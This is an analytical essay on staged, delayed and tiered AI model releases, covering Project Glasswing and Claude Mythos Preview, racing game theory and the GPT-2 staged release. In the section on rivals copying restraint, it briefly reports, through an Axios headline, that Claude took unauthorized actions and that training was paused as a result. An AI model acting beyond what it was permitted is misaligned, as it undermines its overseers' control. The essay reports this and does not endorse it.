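# Staged and Delayed AI Model Releases as a Way to Slow Competition and Buy Time for Safety

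## Ways of holding a model back and how each could slow competitors

AI developers sometimes finish a model but do not put it on general sale. They may keep it for their own use, release it in steps, or reserve its strongest abilities for vetted users. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in this way. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page that set out the plan, the company wrote that it did not intend to make the model generally available, meaning open to any paying customer or member of the public without individual vetting. Access went instead to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's reason was that the model had found thousands of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers),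 including some in every major operating system and web browser, which an attacker with the same model could also find.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability before long and wanted defenders to have it first. Simon Willison (2026), an independent programmer, agreed the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, writing that the restriction sounded necessary to give the software industry time to prepare. Neither presented the restriction as a way to slow other AI companies, but people who worry about the speed of AI development have hoped for that too. If the leading developers held models back, competition between them might ease, and researchers might get more time to make the models safe.

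### From training to release

In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until it performs well. The trained weights are stored as a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability reached at the time.

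The developer's own staff usually get the model first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. Staff can use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Outside customers mostly reach a model through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The weights stay with the developer in both cases, but a developer releasing an open-weight model publishes the weights themselves. The hold is the period between a model being ready for release and its general availability.

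### The options, from closed to open

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper places generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and documentation included. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for the developer to control.

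Staged release fits a little awkwardly on that scale because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe how much access there is. Solaiman classified OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as "staged" although by 2023 anyone could download it. Developers have since split some of the levels, so a more detailed list is now more useful. The GPT-4 example below comes from Stix and colleagues, the other older examples come from Solaiman, and the two from 2026 come from Anthropic.

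| Option | What outsiders get | Example | What a rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | Nothing, perhaps not even news of the model | GPT-4, available inside OpenAI for six months before release | Nothing, barring leaks |
| Withholding with announcement | A paper or selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen | Proof that the result is possible |
| Vetted preview | Use by chosen partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Published test scores |
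| API with limits | Use under rules and quotas | GPT-3 | The model's answers, up to the quota |
| Tiers of ability | A restricted version for most, more for vetted users | Anthropic's security programme of October 2026 | Answers from the restricted version |
| Staged sizes | Small versions first, larger ones later | GPT-2 | Full use of the small versions |
| Open weights | The file itself | BLOOM, from the BigScience research group | A model to run, modify and build on |

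Before Mythos, Gopher and Imagen were also entirely unavailable to the public at first. They contradict Mowshowitz's claim in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos was the first such model other than GPT-2. The Mythos release in April 2026 was unusual because it combined a very capable model, a long public account of its abilities and access by invitation only.

Tiered access, the newest of these arrangements, gives different users different abilities of the same model. Developers enforce the tiers largely with misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which qualifying security professionals get advanced hacking-related abilities with less blocking. Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) had described two of its products, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as two configurations of one model.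 A developer can therefore sell most of a model while holding back part of it, so it is harder than it was in 2019 to say whether a model has been released.

The most important step on the list is from lending a model to handing it over. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard account of why. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access means letting people use the tool while the developer keeps the file. It takes two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may do what. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or vet customers and turn some away. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. A query quota, for instance, makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers.

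Withholding some of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online had the full working model, and the rest could not run it at all. Shevlane had a similar reason for not counting GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions that OpenAI published first were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

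A developer can cut off an API customer or withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful, but it cannot take back published weights. Sharing the weights with even a small group risks a leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting the model on its own servers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

All the restrictive options leave the developer deciding who gets what, and Solaiman considers the concentration of power in a few rich companies one of the strongest arguments for openness. Shevlane replies that open weights let each user run the model but give them no say over how anyone else uses it. On this view, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, which would spread power more than publishing files does. This holds up as a proposal but does not match what happened in April 2026,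 when Anthropic itself extended access to the Glasswing participants. The company's own policy on catastrophic risks had not required the restriction, as Anthropic noted in the model's system card (its long technical and safety report), so the company could also lift it.

### Two clocks

Holding a model back can delay when people outside the company get an ability, or it can slow how fast the best model in existence improves, whoever has it. Much of the disagreement about holds comes from confusing these two effects.

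Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos for widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The public heard about the model six weeks later, when Anthropic announced that it was restricting customers' access. Its own engineers kept their access, and the company wrote that it would keep monitoring how much the model contributed to its AI research.

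How much this matters depends on how much a model speeds up the development of its successors. In April, Anthropic thought the effect was limited. It attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to other causes and concluded that the model did not compress two years of progress into one, the threshold in its risk policy, though it held that view with "less confidence than for any prior model". By November, METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated how much Anthropic's models were accelerating the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,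 Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that project, took the report to mean that Anthropic had already passed its threshold.

Holding back a release can delay public access to a model without slowing frontier development. It might even speed development up, because a company serving fewer customers can use more of its chips for research. But the company also earns less, so it has less to spend on new chips. The freed chips probably matter more than the lost revenue if the hold lasts a few weeks, but the lost revenue might matter more if it lasts years.

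To slow frontier development directly, a measure has to restrict training or internal use. One such measure is a waiting period, a set time during which a company may not use a new model to improve later models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that cover only internal use from rules that cover both internal and external use. An ordinary hold does the opposite of an internal-only rule, because it delays access for customers but not for researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an industry-wide waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days to start with. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed the idea in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and expects it to delay dangerous capabilities by more than a six-week postponement of training would.

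### Why rivals might slow down, or speed up

Holding a model back can still affect the frontier indirectly, most simply by giving competitors less to work with. A company that can query a competitor's model can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation, or use the competitor's model in its own research. Stix and colleagues expect developers nearing human-level general AI to cut back outside access to prevent this, seeking a commercial advantage in a market where the winner may take nearly everything. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a developer withheld a model for commercial advantage or out of caution.

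How much a restricted release keeps from rivals also depends on who gets access. Google, which trains its own frontier models, was a launch partner in Glasswing and had access for defensive security work.

Competitors can learn from a model's success as well as from its answers. Once they know that an approach or a scale of training works, they can invest in it with less risk. A developer that holds a model back silently keeps this knowledge from them, while one that announces the hold reveals it. Anthropic, for example, published benchmark scores along with its reasons for not selling the model. Such an announcement may spur rivals on by giving them a result to beat, and by giving their investors and customers a reason to ask when they will beat it. Secrecy therefore looks better than publicity for slowing competitors, though worse for nearly every other purpose.

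Keeping a model internal limits what outsiders can learn about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release produces user reports, independent research and press coverage, whereas internal use produces none of these unless the company chooses to disclose something. Internal versions may also run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper add that companies use these models to build later ones, so choices that no outsider can examine shape what the public gets and when. According to Stix and colleagues, developers may discover a model's faults only when something fails in daily work.

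Some critics would therefore restrict companies' internal use of a model instead of its public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would allow only publicly released models in internal research, arguing in part that the lag between internal and public models intensifies the race. Under either rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in April 2026 between selling the public a model that could find many zero-days and no longer using it for AI research. Brinton's title suggests that the second outcome would be acceptable. It would slow the frontier, but either rule would also give companies an awkward incentive to release models sooner than they otherwise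 would.

Holding a model back may also ease competitive pressure somewhat. A launch gives a rival's customers a reason to leave, and the rival a reason to hurry its own product through testing. But competitors can take the market from a company that holds back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a long hold by one company alone mostly shifts sales to its competitors.

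The outcome would be different if rivals copied the restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and competitors who lost those recruits take an interest. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as releasing models first to selected partners and slowing some releases, though neither was stopping. This apparent convergence could be imitation, but it could equally be two companies meeting the same dangers at about the same time.

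### When staging makes a release safer

Holding a model back may make its eventual release safer even if it slows no competitor. In *Staged release*, a short sceptical post online by June 2024, Stein-Perlman observed that people regularly recommended the practice to AI companies but hardly anyone had analysed it. The term's meaning had also changed since GPT-2, when it meant publishing weaker versions before the full one. For models behind an API, it had come to mean, loosely, releasing narrowly at first and using that period to notice and fix problems. A company might start with a weaker version, with few users, or without functions such as fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data.

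Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release achieved much at the time, because few releases advanced the frontier substantially and small jumps need no smoothing. A company would have little use for staging if it did four other things well: run tests that bring out a model's dangerous abilities, leave a margin in case the tests underestimate them, make the model resistant to users who try to trick it, and monitor what users send. Stein-Perlman's impression was that no company yet did all four very well, so staging had some value as a substitute and would have more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman tentatively asked companies to first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model carry out long tasks), or to give fuller access only to trusted users and to as few others as the company can closely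 watch. One reader replied that the argument changes for open weights, since staging at least implies not publishing the weights immediately.

By these standards, Mythos Preview was a good candidate for a hold. Anthropic described it as a larger jump than most earlier releases and said it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model. By the same reasoning, a hold should end once the safeguards work or others are selling the same ability, because further waiting then adds little protection against misuse.

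### Three questions to ask of each delay

A leak, a theft or a commercial decision can end a hold early. A company can also end a hold in name only, by selling a restricted version of the model. How long a hold lasted depends on when the model was ready and when the public could use the withheld ability.

The time bought by a hold is how much later an ability becomes widely available because of it. This depends partly on the time to match, which is the number of months from one developer's model to a rival's model of equal measured ability. Suppose a developer holds a model for *H* months, and the first rival to offer an equal one to the general public does so after *M* months. The public gets the ability at whichever date comes first, so the time bought is min(*H*, *M*). If the hold lasts six months and a rival arrives after four, the time bought is four months, and the last two months cost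 the developer sales without adding to the delay. Less distillation should lengthen *M*, and an announcement that spurs competitors should shorten it. A rival who matches the model but also restricts it does not end the delay.

Another question about a delay is what anyone learned or fixed during it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is about companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not about a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend the additional time on serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Evidence of what was learned or fixed is harder to get than release dates, because so much of it comes from the developers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to report publicly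 within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

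## What formal models of racing say about delay

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to study races for dangerous technology. In most of their models, competitors choose how much safety to give up in order to win. These models contain no release dates, so holding back an AI system counts only as one way of trading speed for safety. They cannot be used to calculate how many months a developer should wait, but they show what affects how much a developer loses by holding back. A few recent models include release timing directly.

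### How a lead pays for caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

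A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability, μ, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner when capabilities range widely.

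The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore better only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can thus choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

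This means a company considering holding back a release can be cautious roughly in proportion to its lead. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, none of them can be very cautious alone. A small lead allows more caution if the companies care less about which of them wins.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for three settings:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
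|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages depend on the chosen settings and are not forecasts about real AI, so the general pattern is more useful. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

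In the model, only the winner's AI can do harm, but real developers that come second still release theirs. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the loser's precautions affect the overall risk as well, and finds that both sides then choose less safety. Each side takes fewer precautions because it gets only part of their benefit.

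### What an announcement does to rivals

In the first row of the table, the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. When teams know only their own capabilities, a reckless winner is possible only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if a strong rival is close behind, and for large μ that happens more often. The third row shows that with low enmity and a small μ, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does, an exception that the paper's abstract leaves out.

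The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this with a probability of winning that rises with the size of the lead, and they call the steepness of that rise decisiveness. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a competitor whose lead is worth a tenth of the cost of full safety wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, public information is safer on balance because competitors who learn they are far apart race less hard.

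Whether a company should announce a model it is withholding depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another without ending the race, which suggests that a small lead is worth little. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become much harder to reverse, and announcing a withheld model could become more dangerous. An announcement can also have opposite effects on different rivals. For example, Anthropic's published scores for Mythos Preview might have spurred a company three months behind and discouraged one two years behind.

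Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War history. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States was close behind. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, reversed course, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without prompting rivals to race. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not test the model.

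Armstrong and colleagues' missile example weakens the case for secrecy. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without demonstrating how many they had. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Rumours of a powerful unreleased model could similarly lead rivals to race against something better than what exists. To avoid this, a developer has to keep the model's existence secret or publish enough for rivals to judge it accurately. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy also makes trust harder to build, and competitors need trust to agree on anything.

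### Rivals who are behind

A hold gives rivals time to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on who is behind and how badly they want to win. In its model, two states' knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state the best chance of winning but also carries the greatest risk of a disaster that harms both. This repeated choice is closer to a real decision about a hold than the single choice of a safety level in *Racing to the Precipice*.

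If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the trailing state waits. The shared risk then rises as it catches up. If the two sides are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. In that case, the shared risk falls when it catches up, because it can compete without gambling.

A delay that narrows the gap could therefore calm a desperate competitor or draw a patient one into the race. Companies competing for customers probably resemble the moderately hostile case more often than governments competing for military advantage do, so a narrowing gap is more likely to add to the risk when the competitors are companies.

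*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that making a risky technology somewhat safer can lead competitors to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or even outweigh the improvement. Suppose a company spends a hold building a filter that stops most harmful requests. If it then sells a model that it would otherwise have kept back, the public may face more risk than before. A large enough improvement still reduces the total risk, but a company should judge a partial fix by what it will release as a result, as well as by how many attacks the fix stops.

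### One release ends the hold for everyone

The competitors in the models so far all want to win, but a hold can also fail when every developer cares only about the public good, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that *N* people can each take an action that affects everyone, and that each acts if it seems beneficial. Their estimates contain random errors. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one person takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, *p* is about 16%, and with four people the chance that someone acts is about 50%.

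Suppose that four developers have equally capable models and that making them generally available would do more harm than good. Each developer makes its own estimate of the harms and benefits, and the one with the most optimistic estimate releases its model. The least cautious developer therefore determines when the public gets the capability, however long the other three wait.

The calculation treats errors as independent, which probably overstates this problem for AI companies. They read much of the same research and some share outside testers, so they will often be wrong together. But the calculation also leaves out the profit from release, which gives a company a reason to talk itself into a favourable estimate. A mistaken release is worst with open weights, because nobody can take them back.

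Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share evidence, take a majority vote, or ask why everyone else has held back. Someone who cannot talk to the others can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one of their examples with four people, each should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation, rather than zero. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

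Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge a historical objection to their argument, that much recognised progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, also takes up this point. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. Neither answer settles whether AI companies today are too deferential or too bold, but these companies stand to earn so much from releasing models that excessive deference seems unlikely to be their main problem.

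### An illustration of how rivals shorten a hold

A delay also buys less time when there are more rivals, even if none of them misjudges anything, because only the first to release an equal model matters. In an illustration with invented numbers, a developer plans to hold a model for *D* months. Each of *n* rivals independently matches the model after a random time averaging *m* months and releases its own at once. These times follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a rival that has not yet matched the model is always equally likely to do so in the next month.

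The chance that no rival has arrived by month *t* is e^(−*nt*/*m*), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Adding up this chance over the whole hold gives the average time bought:

(*m*/*n*) × (1 − e^(−*nD*/*m*))

With an average time to match of 12 months, the results are:

| Rivals | Bought by a 6-month hold | Bought by a 12-month hold | Limit for any hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
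| 2 | 3.8 months | 5.2 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 3 months |

A developer that holds back a model for six months has about a 61% chance of not being overtaken in that time if it has one rival, and about a 14% chance if it has four. With four rivals, doubling the hold to a year adds only about ten days of delay on average, though the developer may lose another six months of sales.

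The formula omits several factors that could change the answer a good deal. Rivals may copy the model through distillation, a leak or theft, which shortens the time to match it and may let several of them do so at once. They may also speed up after an announcement, or join the hold. If three of the four rivals agreed to wait as long as the developer did, only the fourth could break the hold, and six months of waiting would gain 4.7 months instead of 2.6.

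These results also depend on assuming that rivals are independent and that each has a constant chance of catching up. Rivals use similar chips and methods, so some may succeed or fail together, and four closely linked rivals would shorten a hold less than four independent ones. The chance of catching up is also not constant, because a rival that is well behind normally cannot do so in the first week. If every rival took exactly 12 months, a six-month hold would gain the full six months regardless of the number of rivals. Measurements of how long rivals take to catch up therefore need to include the variation as well as the average.

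### When developers can wait together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, analyse when competitors might join in such restraint in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They count a willingness to delay release as part of responsible development, and they define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies can cooperate in this sense while still competing to build better models.

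Take two companies, and let *p* be the probability that the first company gives to the second one cooperating. The first company values cooperation by both at *a*, cooperating alone at *b*, being the only one to defect at *c*, and defection by both at *d*. It should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each term corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation easier. The right-hand column applies these conditions to holds.

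| Condition | Effect in the formula | What would help a joint hold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *p* | Ways to check that the other company is really waiting |
| Shared upside | Higher *a* | Safety repairs that benefit both companies |
| Low exposure | Higher *b* | Customers who stay with a company that waits alone |
| Low advantage | Lower *c* | Penalties or lost business for releasing too early |
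| Shared downside | Lower *d* | A belief that a disaster would damage the whole industry |

With invented values of *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, a company does better by cooperating if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If defecting alone becomes more profitable, so that *c* = 3.5, the required probability rises to 67%. At *c* = 5, the company does better by defecting even if it is certain the other will cooperate. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation particularly hard, because a company that is nearly level with another has more to gain by defecting. Today's leading companies are only a few months apart, which limits what one company can do alone and makes a joint delay harder to maintain.

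Companies that release many models can reward cooperation in the next round and respond to a betrayal by ending their own restraint, which players of a single game cannot do. Askell and colleagues think that very rapid progress would make this less effective, because a company might expect one round to decide everything. They also note that being first is not always valuable, because latecomers to a market can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. If that advantage is large, a company loses less by delaying a release than the racing models suggest.

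Other industries show that self-regulation can work with outside support. Askell and colleagues describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body run by the operators of American nuclear plants, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real sanctions. If so, AI companies would probably keep to a joint delay for longer if someone outside the industry could punish the first company to break it.

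Trust also changes the advice about secrecy. In the racing models, the dangerous information is about capability, whereas Askell and colleagues want companies to share information about their intentions and conduct. A developer could in principle keep the two separate by letting an outside body confirm that it is observing a hold, without publishing the held model's scores. Confirming the hold would still reveal that the developer has a model it considers worth holding.

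### Models that include a release date

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) analyzes two firms that each choose when to release an AI model. The models improve over time, with diminishing returns. The first firm to release takes more than half the market, and both firms value early profits more than late ones. A poor model harms the public, but the firms ignore this harm. Waiting improves the product but risks losing the larger share, so each firm has a reason to release slightly before the other.

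In Qi's worked example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market, and both firms release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units. A firm without a competitor would wait until 2.40, and a planner who also counted harm to the public would wait until 2.64. In this example, most of the haste comes from fear of coming second and only a little from indifference to public harm. That split depends on how heavily the planner weighs harm, so it is not an estimate for the AI industry. Still, it suggests that even a company that cared fully about safety would release too early if it could not trust its competitor to wait.

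Promises help in Qi's model only if others can observe a breach and punish it. As an example of restraint giving way under competition, Qi cites Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a commitment to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them if safety measures lagged behind. According to Qi, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals went ahead. Yet two months later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any such commitment from its rivals, so competition evidently does not always stop a company from holding back a model on its own.

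Suppose a regulator makes each firm wait for a fixed period after declaring its model finished, and forbids changes in the meantime. In the algebra in Qi's appendix, the wait reduces the payoffs from leading and from following by the same factor, which cancels out, so firms should finish when they would have anyway and release the same model later. Qi's boldest claim, which this algebra does not support, is that firms would declare their models finished earlier, reach the market on the same date as before, and sell a worse product. Qi accepts that the delay makes the released model better if developers may keep improving it during the wait.

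A deeper problem is that Qi assumes a better AI system always does less harm. That may be true of a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes as it improves, but it is false of a system like Mythos Preview, which is useful to attackers because it is so good at finding software flaws. Qi's model cannot distinguish between extra months of training, which might make such a system more dangerous, and extra months of work on safeguards, which would make it less so.

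*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. An AI developer chooses a release window, which sets how much capability defenders and attackers have at each moment as they compete. Defenders' welfare depends on how far their capability exceeds the attackers', not on the level both share. If everyone gets the same powerful model on the same day, defenders may have to work harder just to keep their position. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair flaws that attackers cannot yet find as easily. The best window balances this benefit against the drawbacks of making everyone else wait.

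This is the clearest theoretical case for a programme like Project Glasswing. It applies even if the hold does not slow AI development, but it requires attackers and defenders to get their capability from the same developer. A rival's release, a leak or a theft can give attackers an equal model and end the defenders' head start early. With the four invented rivals above, a planned six-month head start would last only 2.6 months on average. The defenders who get access must also be the ones who can repair the important software, and its users must install the repairs before the head start ends.

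Attackers can also respond to the head start that staged access gives defenders. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* uses another economic model to compare withholding an AI model, staging access to it and releasing it immediately. In its results, none of the three options is best in every case. It also varies liability, the share of the harm that the law makes someone pay for. Stronger liability encourages more defensive work, but attackers who expect repairs hurry to strike before they are made. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents. With a longer head start, the best level of liability stays the same or rises, because defenders can do more of their work while attackers have no access. If wider access is very valuable, though, a shorter head start with weaker liability can be better.

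### The case for releasing early

Supporters of early release argue that a hold also delays learning. OpenAI has argued that gradual deployment avoids sudden jumps. If developers release a series of modestly better models, people can adjust to each one, and faults can come to light before the models become more powerful. After a long hold, the public meets several steps of progress at once, because development has continued inside the company. Users also find problems that a company's own testers miss. In an extension of Qi's model, a firm can learn from users by first releasing an AI model to a fraction of them, then deciding whether to go further once it knows more about the risk. The more uncertain the harm, the more valuable the trial, though a large reward for being first shortens it.

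In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024), whose spouse is Anthropic's president, applies the same thinking to safety practices. Karnofsky argues that companies should publish preliminary safety policies and revise them often, as technology companies do with products. One example is an if-then commitment, in which a company says it will add certain protections if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability. A mature science of AI risk could be decades away, and some questions, such as how much a future model would help someone build a biological weapon, may have no well-grounded answer until models with that ability exist.

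Karnofsky's argument does not show that companies should release models early. A company can easily replace a poor policy, but a dangerous model may do its damage before anyone replaces it. The argument does apply to how a hold should end. A developer that promises to wait until it fully understands the risks may be promising to wait for decades, and it will probably break that promise under commercial pressure. A hold tied to a specific test or repair is easier to keep, and outsiders can tell when the developer has met the condition.

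The main objection to early release is that learning from failures works only if the failures are small enough to survive. Askell and colleagues warn that a wait-and-see approach exposes the public to harm that may be catastrophic or irreversible, and that such harm becomes more likely as systems grow more capable and people rely on them for more. Early release also gives rivals more to copy and more reason to hurry.

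Much of the disagreement depends on how many users a developer needs to learn from and how much better the new model is. A few hundred security teams might find most of the flaws in a hacking tool's safeguards, but a few hundred users would reveal little about how millions of teenagers will use a companion chatbot. When each model is only slightly better than the last, capabilities reach the public gradually even if every model is released immediately. After a large jump in capability, selling the model to everyone at once would produce the shock that OpenAI's argument was meant to avoid, and giving access to progressively larger groups would be more gradual.

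## GPT-2 in 2019: a nine-month release in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, though it made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a version about 8% of that size and withheld the full model for nearly nine months. GPT-2 became the standard precedent for staged release. OpenAI treated the delay as an experiment and wrote up the results, so outsiders can check much of what the delay achieved.

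### Four releases and the reasons for them

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI, listed the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI did not expect to keep the ability to itself for long. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The company was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and hoped the decision would serve as a case study in when to publish AI research.

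In February, OpenAI announced no stages or timetable and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It revised its position in May, according to MIT Technology Review, and adopted the term "staged release".

The smallest version, released in February, had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, when OpenAI judged that many others could already train something similar. A version with 774 million came out on 20 August with OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019). ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November. Some accounts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, the figures OpenAI used at first.

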